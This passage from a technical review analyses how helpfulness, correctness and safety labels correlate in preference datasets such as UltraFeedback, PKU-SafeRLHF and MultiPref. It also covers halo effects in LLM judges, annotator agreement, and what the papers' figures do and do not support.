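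They then trained only on the 30% of pairs where the other aspects most strongly supported the label. To find these pairs, they trained a small reward model for each aspect. If a pair's label comes from aspect $k$, its "preference divergence" is

$$PD = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \left[ r_{k'}(\text{preferred}) - r_{k'}(\text{rejected}) \right]$$

where $r_{k'}$ is the score from the reward model for another aspect. The more the other aspects favour the preferred response, the more negative the sum becomes. With the most negative pairs, the win rate was 26.1% at the 10% conflict level and 24.7% at the 30% level. When they did the opposite and selected the most positive pairs, the model ended up worse than before training.

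These results show that conflicting labels are bad for a model that will be judged on overall preference, but not that the labels are wrong. A label that contradicts the overall preference should lower the win rate whether GPT-4 made a mistake or the two responses involve a real trade-off. For example, if one response admits ignorance and the other offers a confident guess that is mostly useful, an accurate rater could find the first more honest and the second more helpful.

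Much of the conflict could still be noise. Having GPT-4 rate the same responses again could test this, because real trade-offs should mostly reappear in the same pairs, while random errors should not.

### How a high correlation fits with a 30% conflict rate

UltraFeedback has four aspects, which form six pairs, and a disagreement in any one pair counts as a conflict. A conflict rate of 30% therefore doesn't by itself show that the aspects are only loosely related. With just two attributes, the same rate would mean a correlation of only 0.40 between the preference labels, but that conversion doesn't work for four.

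To see how much difference this makes, suppose the differences between two responses on the four aspects follow a normal distribution, with the same correlation $r$ between every two aspects. The chance that two given aspects favour different responses is then

$$c = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

If $r$ is 0.87, two given aspects disagree in about 16% of pairs. Numerical integration gives a 30% chance that the four don't all agree. The correlation between one aspect and the average of all four is

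$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 3r}{4}}$$

or about 0.95, so a single aspect goes against the average in about 10% of pairs. Both results match the figures from Zhang and colleagues. Aspects can therefore correlate at nearly 0.9 and still produce conflicts in 30% of pairs, mostly where the two responses are close in quality.

The value of 0.87 is an illustration and probably too high for UltraFeedback. Ties are common on a five-point scale and don't count as conflicts, so real ratings would produce fewer conflicts than this model at the same correlation. Choosing the best response for every pair also reduces conflicts. Both effects make 30% compatible with a lower correlation.

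### A factor analysis of GPT-4o's judgements

A high correlation between two attributes may come from real differences in quality or from a halo effect. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues studied this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer. They asked the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict, all in one reply. The prompt told the judge not to mix the criteria.

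They collected 12,000 judgements from GPT-4o on each criterion, converted them to a scale from 1 to 5, and ran a factor analysis. This method looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between ratings. It models each standardised rating $x_j$ as a weighted sum of the factors $f_k$ plus a remainder $u_j$ that belongs to that rating alone:

$$x_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_k + u_j$$

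The weight $\lambda_{jk}$ is called a loading. When the factors are uncorrelated, as they are here, it equals the correlation between the rating and the factor. The sum of a rating's squared loadings is its communality, which is the share of its variation that the factors explain. Feuer and colleagues found three factors and named them quality, accuracy and brevity:

| Criterion | Loading on quality | Loading on accuracy | Loading on brevity | Communality |
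|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.93 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.87 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

Correctness, completeness and style all load at about 0.8 on the quality factor. The exact split into factors deserves little weight, because five ratings have only ten correlations between them, too few to determine three factors uniquely. The correlations that the loadings imply are more informative. To get the one for any two criteria, multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products:

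$$r_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik} \lambda_{jk}$$

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, correctness, completeness and style correlate with each other at 0.81 to 0.90. Conciseness correlates at about −0.28 with completeness and −0.29 with style. Safety correlates at only 0.14 to 0.18 with correctness, completeness and style.

GPT-4o evidently did not rate every attribute alike, since its ratings for conciseness and safety were distinct from the rest. The close link between correctness, completeness and style could be a halo effect, but the definitions also overlap. The judge's prompt defined correctness to include following the user's instructions on style and formatting. A factor analysis can't distinguish a halo effect from overlapping definitions or from real differences in the quality of the answers.

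### Whether safety was independent or rarely came up

Feuer and colleagues call the low communality of safety troubling and take it to mean that safety measures something almost entirely independent of the other criteria. But if few of the questions raised safety issues, range restriction would also make the communality low.

Arena-Hard-Auto does seem to contain few such questions. Feuer and colleagues sorted its topics into 11 groups, such as programming, mathematics, business and gaming, and only the cybersecurity and cryptography group obviously involves potential harm. The judge was also prompted to declare a tie when in doubt, and most models had nearly identical safety scores.

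A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge declares a tie on safety for all but a share $p$ of the answers, and safety correlates with correctness at $r_p$ within that share. If the verdicts on safety in that share also average out to a tie, and correctness has the same mean and spread there as elsewhere, the correlation over all the answers is

$$r_{\text{all}} = r_p \sqrt{p}$$

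If safety matters in 5% of answers and has a correlation of 0.70 with correctness among them (both numbers are invented), the overall correlation is 0.16, which is in the range that the loadings imply. Safety and correctness could therefore be strongly related where safety matters and still look almost independent across the whole benchmark.

Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with independence. Feuer and colleagues compared models' average scores, using four judges. On average, models' safety scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with their overall scores. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels much of the noise in single verdicts, so a relation that is barely visible among individual answers can become strong among models.

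Most likely, then, safety had a weak positive correlation with the other criteria, and a shortage of relevant questions hid much of it. The correlation may exist because weaker models give less safe answers, or because judges rate a model's answers as safer when they seem good in other ways. We can't infer much from either explanation about dangerous requests, where the more complete answer may be more harmful.

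*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds to the evidence that safety rarely came up. It applied the same five criteria to Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B as judges. The judges failed to give a usable verdict on safety more often than on the other criteria, sometimes answering that safety did not apply.

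### Correlations above 0.93

In the 2025 paper, the Spearman correlations, averaged over the four judges, were above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges can't meaningfully distinguish between the criteria. These correlations are higher than the loadings imply for GPT-4o, probably because they come from rankings of models rather than ratings of single answers. If a strong model's answers are more correct, more complete and better written than a weak model's, the rankings on those three criteria will agree even if the judge shows no halo effect.

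The overall verdicts also complicate a simple halo explanation. If one general impression determined a judge's scores, those scores should predict its overall verdict well. Feuer and colleagues found that scores on the five criteria explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, which fits a halo reasonably well. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they explained about 29% when it reasoned before answering and only 10% to 13% when it did not, even though its scores on the criteria were closely related to each other. Random variation in the verdicts may be part of the reason, but any general impression behind the scores can't simply have been the judge's overall preference.

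### Halo in models and people

To measure a halo, researchers need to remove the correlation that comes from real quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) attempted this with student essays, using hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies. Each model scored every essay three times.

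Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The halo measure is the average correlation across competencies between the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to do so on argument, the residuals correlate, which suggests that a shared impression influenced both scores. Adjusting for the three factors lowered the correlations between the judges' scores on different competencies from a range of 0.48 to 0.79 to a range of 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26.

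As planned, Sunkavalli compared the language models with trained people who had scored English essays in the ASAP collection. The human raters had almost no halo on one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07) and a halo of 0.26 on another, for a combined average of 0.15. The language models' halo was 0.116 higher than that average, just above the threshold of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance.

However, the people and the models had scored different essays, in different languages, on different qualities. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the raters together. This reversed the result:

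| Essay set | Halo in models, range | Halo in models, median | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the original comparison but still considers the question unresolved. The check was unplanned. It followed an independent review of the first result, and might not have been run if that result had favoured the models.

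Analysing people and models together may exaggerate the human halo, which is another reason not to conclude that models have less halo than people. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the models. With 11 models and two people in the analysis, the estimate of each essay's quality depends mostly on the models. If people valued an essay more highly than the models did, all their scores for it would be higher than predicted, which would look like a halo. The audit gives no good evidence that language models have more halo than trained people, and only weak evidence that they have less. It also concerns essays, and raters may behave differently with chatbot responses.

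### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper models score 125 essays again, with a separate request for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This is the most direct evidence that some of the correlation between a model's ratings comes from producing them together. Part of the drop could be due to noise, since separate requests add random variation to each score independently.

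GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback one aspect at a time, so its ratings probably contain less halo than if it had given all four scores in one reply. Separate prompts don't seem to remove the effect entirely, given the remaining 0.16 in the essay test. A model given the same response four times may well produce a similar overall judgment each time.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues also compared scoring the five criteria in one reply with scoring them separately. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause their close agreement. That seems right for comparisons between models, where real differences in quality are large, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect in the ratings of individual responses. Sunkavalli found an improvement in those ratings, and they matter more for preference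 data.

Results on accuracy are similar for more recent models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score text from seven benchmarks, including a sample of HelpSteer2. Each model judged one criterion at a time and, in a separate run, the whole rubric at once. The method made little difference to the paper's main conclusions. With both methods, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets of text with graded scales. Judging the whole rubric at once cost a little over half as much as judging criteria separately for the OpenAI and Google models, and about four-fifths as much for DeepSeek's.

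These results are weaker evidence about halo than they might seem, because Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human labels, not correlations between criteria. On HelpSteer2, the three models matched the human score exactly in 39% to 55% of cases when they judged one criterion at a time. A fixed guess that ignored the response would have matched 60%. But human scores for correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 are almost interchangeable, so a model that separated the two attributes better than the annotators did would match their labels less often and be scored as less accurate.

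## Helpfulness and safety labels on the same responses in PKU-SafeRLHF

HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback have no safety ratings, but three related datasets from Peking University do. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same responses separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected data the same way over three rounds of model training. PKU-SafeRLHF followed in 2024, with new prompts and GPT-4 assisting the annotators.

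How often the more helpful of two responses is also the safer one depends a good deal on what annotators were told to count as helpful and on how many of the responses were safe.

### How annotators labelled the responses

The prompts in BeaverTails come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions, wrote several responses to each prompt. The responses average 61 words in the smaller release of the dataset.

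Annotators labelled the data in two stages. They first read a prompt and a response together and checked for 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The response counted as safe only if the exchange posed no risk of any kind. A dangerous question did not by itself make the exchange unsafe, since a good answer can remove the risk. Annotators then saw several responses to the same prompt, with their safety labels, and ranked them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one on harmlessness.

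For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues expanded the list to 19 harm categories and added three levels of severity. Minor harm is harm that individuals can deal with, moderate harm requires a government or professional agency, and severe harm requires national or international resources. Even when two unsafe responses had the same severity, annotators had to say which was safer. GPT-4 suggested labels and wrote an analysis of each response, which the annotators used to refine their judgement.

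Ji and colleagues chose the response pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF to be dissimilar. After generating one response, they generated ten alternatives, kept the three least similar to it, removed any that were garbled and picked one of the rest at random. This probably produced more pairs with a clear difference in safety than pairing two ordinary responses to the same prompt would have.

### Correlations between harm categories

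The large correlation table in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper covers only harm categories, not helpfulness. Each category is a yes-or-no label on a response, and a correlation measures how strongly two labels tend to occur together. The correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55, because embezzlement, for example, can count as both. BeaverTails reports a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech.

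Most of the other correlations in PKU-SafeRLHF are low or negative, which is largely what one would expect from how the researchers built the dataset. They generated prompts for each category separately, and annotators could leave out a category if its harm was much less serious than another's. If 19 equally common categories never overlapped, every pair would have a correlation of −1/18, or about −0.06.

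The relationship between helpfulness and safety could still differ by harm category. Instructions for breaking into a computer are harmful because they are useful, while a response that insults the user is harmful and probably useless. Comparing helpfulness and harmlessness labels within each category would help show whether the relationship differs, but the papers don't do this.

### Judging helpfulness regardless of harm

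The BeaverTails guidelines state that harm should not affect the helpfulness ranking. Annotators had to "exclude safety and correctness" and consider only whether a response gave the user what they asked for. The guidelines add that "law, morality, human nature, etc., are not important". If someone asks for a plan to commit a crime, the more detailed and practical plan ranks as more helpful.

Ji and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as independent, meaning that annotators should judge each without regard to the other. The resulting labels can still be strongly correlated. If annotators follow the instruction, they will usually rate a response that complies with a dangerous request as more helpful and less safe than a refusal, which makes the correlation negative. If they instead mark harmful responses down on helpfulness, the correlation becomes more positive.

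The instruction also has different effects depending on how many of the responses in a pair are safe:

- **Neither is safe.** The more detailed response tends to be both more helpful and more harmful, so the labels should often conflict.
- **One is safe.** The safe response automatically gets the "safer" label, so a conflict occurs whenever annotators find the unsafe response more helpful.
- **Both are safe.** The labels should usually agree. The BeaverTails guidelines rank a refusal that includes advice, facts or legal information as safer than a flat refusal, and the extra information should make it more helpful too. Such refusals are also likely to be longer, so length may contribute to the agreement.

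The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines changed the definition of helpfulness used in BeaverTails. Accuracy, which BeaverTails annotators had to ignore, became the highest priority, followed by the amount of relevant information and how well the response follows instructions. Ji and colleagues still treat safety as a separate attribute, but the guidelines warn annotators that it "often conflicts" with the others, especially when the question is unsafe. For example, if the question is about making a bomb, each gain in accuracy or detail makes the response less safe. An annotator who has read this may expect the labels to conflict and choose them accordingly.

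But accuracy can also favour the safe response. Another example in the guidelines is a question about how to capture a Florida panther, an endangered animal. One response describes capture with tranquillisers. The other, which the guidelines treat as correct, explains the legal consequences and suggests supporting conservation. On questions like this, an annotator who puts accuracy first will choose the same response for helpfulness and for safety.

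Ji and colleagues published two labelled pairs. In the first, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favor different responses. A user asks how to steal classified information from a government database, and both responses describe methods and count as severe harm. Annotators labelled the longer response more helpful and the shorter one more harmless. In the second pair, the labels favor the same response. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response suggests using an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators chose the warning as both safer and more helpful.

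The bribery example is hard to reconcile with judging helpfulness regardless of harm, since only the unsafe response tries to do what the user asked. The annotators may have let the harm influence their choice. But the unsafe response also gave poor advice. It suggested having the official sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would itself be evidence. Under the newer guidelines, bad advice is a legitimate reason to prefer the other response. Two examples are too few to tell which explanation is more common.

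### How far annotators agreed

The table shows how often annotators agreed on each label, with the corresponding correlation in brackets (assuming no ties and random order):

| Collection | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | One combined judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, larger release | 62.39% (0.25) | 60.91% (0.22) | not reported |
| Safe RLHF | 69.00% (0.38) | 66.53% (0.33) | 61.65% (0.23) |

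Dai and colleagues tested the value of separating the two attributes by asking annotators for a single overall preference between responses from the first round of training. Agreement was lower than for either separate label. The researchers' approval rate when they checked samples of the work also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. They conclude that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately spares annotators the confusion of weighing one against the other.

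This explanation is plausible, because two annotators can agree that one response is more helpful and the other is safer, yet disagree about which is better overall. The gap also allows a crude estimate of how often the two attributes conflict. Suppose annotators making a combined judgement agree about 68% of the time when the attributes favour the same response, and 50% of the time when they don't. An overall agreement rate of 61.65% would then mean that the attributes conflict in about a third of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

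That estimate deserves little confidence. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the separate labels only 61% to 62% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the combined judgement in Safe RLHF. Agreement can evidently differ between datasets by as much as the effect that Dai and colleagues attribute to separating the questions. They also mention that annotators may have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled" attributes, which is why they wrote detailed guides.

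Low agreement makes a raw conflict rate hard to interpret, because noisy labels conflict even when the attributes don't. If different people judged two identical attributes as reliably as the BeaverTails labels, their labels would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.22}$, or about 0.23, and would conflict in about 38% of pairs. If the attributes were perfectly opposed, the labels would conflict in about 62%. For Safe RLHF, the range is about 32% to 68%. These limits don't apply when the same person makes both judgements, because that person's errors may be related.

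Annotators in BeaverTails agreed on harmlessness 60.91% of the time, which is surprisingly low given that safe responses had to rank above unsafe ones. If all annotators worked from the same safety labels, they should have agreed on every pair with exactly one safe response. Then, even if they agreed on only half of the other pairs, at most 22% of pairs could have had exactly one safe response. Random pairing would give about 49%, since 45% of labelled responses were safe. Either responses to the same prompt usually had the same safety label, or different annotators worked from different labels.

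### Conflict rates

The BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF papers do not report how often the more helpful response was the less safe one, either overall or by the number of safe responses in the pair, so they give no rate to convert to a correlation. Dai and colleagues chart how many pairs had two, one or no safe responses in each round of Safe RLHF, but not which response annotators found more helpful. The labels are public, so other researchers can count the pairs where the helpfulness and safety labels conflict.

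The closest result in the BeaverTails paper comes from a reward model that Ji and colleagues trained on the helpfulness rankings. They plotted its scores for safe and unsafe responses and described the scores as "not significantly correlated" with the safety label, but gave no coefficient. The comparison also pools responses to different prompts, so helpfulness and safety could still have a strong positive or negative relation among responses to the same prompt.

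A single conflict rate would also be hard to generalise from, because it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses. Let $p_k$ be the share of pairs with $k$ safe responses and $c_k$ the conflict rate among them. The overall rate is

$$c = p_0 c_0 + p_1 c_1 + p_2 c_2$$

The table below uses invented conflict rates in line with the guidelines, so that labels usually conflict unless both responses are safe. It applies the same rates to two samples, one from a model that gives mostly unsafe responses and one from a model that gives mostly safe ones:

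| Safe responses in the pair | Conflict rate | Correlation | Share of pairs, mostly unsafe sample | Share of pairs, mostly safe sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | −0.20 | 82% | 5% |
| One | 70% | −0.40 | 16% | 15% |
| Two | 20% | +0.60 | 2% | 80% |

The annotators behave identically in both samples, but the correlation is −0.22 in the mostly unsafe sample and +0.41 in the mostly safe one. The overall conflict rates are about 61% and about 30%, respectively.

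A shift of this kind probably happened during Safe RLHF. Each round used responses from the model being trained at the time, and the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. Dai and colleagues added new red-teaming prompts along the way, which would have slowed the change in the training data. Still, a correlation from the first round may not hold for the third, let alone for a modern assistant that refuses most dangerous requests.

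### Why "safer" does not mean "safe"

The harmlessness label in a preference pair is relative, so one response is labeled "safer" even if both explain how to commit a crime. Developers who use the label to teach a model what a safe response looks like may therefore teach it to treat a harmful response as safe.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked how often the response chosen as safer was actually safe. They had GPT-4o-mini classify every response in 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs as safe or unsafe, and it judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. They then kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 6,962 pairs (16.0%). They applied the same filter to single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where the usual problem was that the rejected response was also safe.

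Their published percentages are enough to work out the full mix of pairs:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF pairs where exactly one response was safe, the safety label was wrong only about 2% of the time, compared with about 18% in Anthropic's data. Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF safety labels "effectively inverted", but these figures don't support that description. The main problem in PKU-SafeRLHF is that most pairs had no safe response to choose.

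The cleaning makes sense because its purpose was to train models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. When both responses are unsafe, this can teach the model to prefer a harmful answer. But discarding those pairs would be a mistake when measuring how helpfulness relates to safety. They contain the cases in which a response is safer because it is less detailed, and a correlation from the cleaned data would reflect only pairs with one safe response.

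The 82.2% also probably doesn't apply to PKU-SafeRLHF as a whole. GPT-4o-mini rated about 90% of all the responses in the cleaning study's pairs unsafe. But when Ji and colleagues tested several safety filters on PKU-SafeRLHF, the error rates they reported imply that only about 45% to 50% of the test responses were unsafe by the dataset's own labels. Safe responses always rank above unsafe ones, so if half of all responses are safe, at least half of the "safer" ones must be safe too, compared with 17.8% in the cleaning study.

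The filter tests may have used an unusually safe sample, or the cleaning study an unusually unsafe one. GPT-4o-mini may also have been stricter than the annotators, though Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence against this. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their own judgements on 93.0% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were calling an unsafe response safe. But those responses came from other models answering other prompts, so its errors on PKU-SafeRLHF could be different.

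### Evidence of wrong labels

Kumar and colleagues give one example of a reversed label. A user asks how to hide a license plate so they can steal petrol. The chosen response makes a confused suggestion about where to put the plate, while the rejected response only asks whether anything would help. Their table suggests that clear reversals like this are rare, but it only shows them in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Most pairs have two unsafe responses, and the table doesn't show how those are ordered.

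Annotator agreement suggests more frequent errors. In the larger release of BeaverTails, annotators agreed on whether a response was safe 81.68% of the time. If safe and unsafe responses are equally easy to mislabel, and annotators make mistakes independently, about 10% of individual labels are wrong and about 19% of pairs have at least one wrong label. Averaging over several annotators would reduce these rates. Responses had 3.34 annotations on average in the larger release, but only one each in the smaller release. Some of the apparent errors will be reasonable differences of opinion. Ji and colleagues found that annotators disagreed with the researchers about sensitive topics such as gun control.

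Even so, the safety label is more reliable than the rankings. After allowing for chance, its agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 between two annotators, compared with 0.22 for the harmlessness ranking. People apparently find it easier to judge whether a response is safe than which of two is safer. Splitting the task into two stages also helped. In an early version, annotators assessed safety and ranked the responses in one step, and disagreements over safety made much of the ranking data unusable.

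For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 86.2% of the time. The paper does not give separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators may have agreed more because they saw GPT-4's analysis before deciding, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

Errors that affect both labels can move their correlation in either direction. Annotators could see which responses were unsafe while ranking them for helpfulness. Someone who disapproves of an unsafe response may rank it lower on both attributes, which would hide some of the conflict between helpfulness and safety. An annotator who expects the two to conflict might instead rank an unsafe response higher on helpfulness, which would exaggerate the conflict.

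### Choosing only the pairs that conflict

Research on trade-offs often uses PKU-SafeRLHF, and some studies need pairs in which helpfulness and safety favour different responses. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) combine a model focused on helpfulness, the Primary, with a more cautious model, the Guardian. The Primary scores the possible responses. If the top response leads by more than a set threshold, the system uses it, and otherwise the Guardian chooses among the leading candidates. They set the threshold from a few hundred examples so that the expected loss of safety stays below a limit chosen by the user. They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF with models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

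The loss on each example is the difference between the Guardian's score for the safest response and its score for the safest response that the Primary would accept. If both models prefer the same response, there is no loss and nothing to trade off. With two responses per prompt and no help from the Guardian, the average loss is therefore

$$\bar{L} = c \times \bar{g}$$

where $c$ is the conflict rate between the two models and $\bar{g}$ is the average difference in the Guardian's scores among conflicting pairs.

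A researcher can make such a test more demanding by using only conflicting pairs, which sets $c$ to 1. This is a reasonable way to study how a method handles hard cases, but it forces the correlation between the labels to −1. If the labels conflict in 30% of the full data, their correlation is 0.40. Keeping all the conflicting pairs and a fifth of the others would raise the conflict rate to 68% and lower the correlation to −0.36. Using the conflicting pairs alone would make the average loss more than three times as large as in the full data. The opposition between the labels and the size of the trade-off in the selected pairs therefore don't generalize to the full dataset.

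### Training on both labels

Results from training provide another kind of evidence on whether helpfulness and safety are opposed. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, which they call cost. They then trained the assistant to maximise predicted helpfulness $J_R$ while keeping predicted cost $J_C$, measured relative to a limit, at or below zero:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

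$\theta$ stands for the assistant's parameters and $\lambda$ is the penalty on harm, which rises when responses are too harmful and falls when they are safe enough.

After three rounds, human evaluators rated the assistant higher than Alpaca-7B, with reported gains of 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. The evaluators therefore found the assistant more helpful even though it had largely stopped giving harmful responses. If they had judged helpfulness entirely regardless of harm, the assistant would probably have lost many comparisons on dangerous requests. They may have valued informative refusals, or Alpaca-7B's responses may simply have been poor.

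Dai and colleagues did find a trade-off when they replaced the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. The lowest values improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the highest did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, though still worse than the adjustable penalty. Apparently, a weak model can improve on both attributes, though pushing hard on either one eventually damages the other.

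## Safety ratings on ordinary conversations

PKU-SafeRLHF and the datasets before it use prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful responses. Most conversations with an assistant are about ordinary things like recipes or gifts, and two responses to the same question are usually both harmless. When people rate safety in these conversations, they rarely find the more helpful response less safe. That may only be because the responses seldom differ in safety.

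### How often one person's ratings conflict in MultiPref

In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. They could declare a tie, and ties on harmlessness are probably common because most of the prompts come from everyday use. But according to *Diverging Preferences*, some prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and one prompt in the dataset is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

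Pan and colleagues analysed 4,847 judgements by the 80 people who had rated enough comparisons. In 3,515 of these, the person preferred one response overall, and the other 1,332 (27%) were ties. In 3,269 of the 3,515, the person rated one response better on at least one attribute and worse on none. In the remaining 246, the attributes either conflicted or were all tied. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore favoured different responses in at most 7.0% of the judgements with an overall preference. The equivalent limit is 5.2% in an earlier batch of judgements by the same people.

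Conflicts could also explain the overall ties, since someone who finds one response more helpful and the other safer may rate the two equal overall, but this seems uncommon. Pan and colleagues searched the earlier batch for comparisons in which a person's attribute ratings conflicted, including overall ties, and took at most eight per person. They found 225 among 7,337 judgements, or about 3%, with none from 13 people. The limit of eight means the true share is somewhat higher, but their figures imply that at most 11 people reached it.

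A low conflict rate doesn't show that helpfulness and harmlessness are positively correlated, because a tie on either attribute can't be a conflict. The correlation depends on how often people had a preference on both attributes. The table below applies the 7.0% limit to several possible frequencies, using the conversion from conflict rates to correlations. This calculation is not in the paper.

| Share of judgements with a preference on both attributes | Highest possible conflict rate among them | Lowest possible correlation |
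|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | −0.40 |
| 14% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 23% | +0.53 |
| 50% | 14% | +0.72 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness must be strongly and positively related if people had a preference on both in half of the judgements. If people had a preference on both in only a tenth, the two could still be negatively related in those judgements. The individual annotations are public, so anyone can count the ties to find out which row is closest.

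Raters sometimes all see the same conflict between attributes. Pan and colleagues found 73 comparisons in which all four people agreed on the direction of all three attributes, and the attributes conflicted in 23 of them. That share is much higher than the rate in individual judgements. Complete agreement is rare and probably occurs mostly on pairs with unusually obvious differences, such as a refusal next to an answer that complies.

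Language models often missed these conflicts. Pan and colleagues showed four models the 23 pairs in both orders and told them to name no winner if the attributes conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgements, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Both models followed the rule, but they had rated the attributes differently from the four people and so found no conflict. Data rated by models may therefore show fewer conflicts than data rated by people.

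### Personal standards or ratings that fit the verdict

In the test by Pan and colleagues, people's own attribute ratings contradicted their overall choice in 0.6% of cases, while other people's ratings did so in 28.8%. Across all of their judgements with an overall preference, 73 of the 80 people had fewer mismatches with their own ratings than with other people's, and the other seven had the same number with both.

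Either people judge each attribute sincerely by their own standards, or they decide which response they like and then adjust the attribute ratings to fit (a halo effect).

The 28.8% figure is weak evidence for either reading, because it mostly reflects how often people disagree about which response is better. A person's own ratings match that person's choice almost perfectly, so using someone else's ratings is nearly the same as using someone else's choice. When Pan and colleagues used the ratings of one other person, the mismatch was 29.9%. If that is roughly how often two people choose different responses, their choices correlate at about 0.40. Disagreement this frequent would produce the gap under either reading.

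The 0.6% is also less striking than it looks, because the comparison leaves out every case in which a person's preferences on the attributes conflicted. In the remaining cases, the person had no stated reason to choose the other response. If truthfulness and harmlessness were usually tied, the result means only that people prefer the response they find more helpful, as they did in HelpSteer2. A halo effect on harmlessness would be visible only where people preferred one response on harmlessness.

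One way to separate the readings is to look at why people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* did this by hand for samples of comparisons on which annotators had clearly favoured different responses. A comparison could have several causes:

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
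| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or made-up facts in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, which supports the idea of personal standards. The examples fit this conclusion. In one, a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer discuss whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and people could sincerely prefer either answer. But the researchers inferred the causes by comparing the responses, which can show that annotators had a sensible reason to disagree but not that they acted on it. Someone who likes short answers might still rate the short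 one as more truthful.

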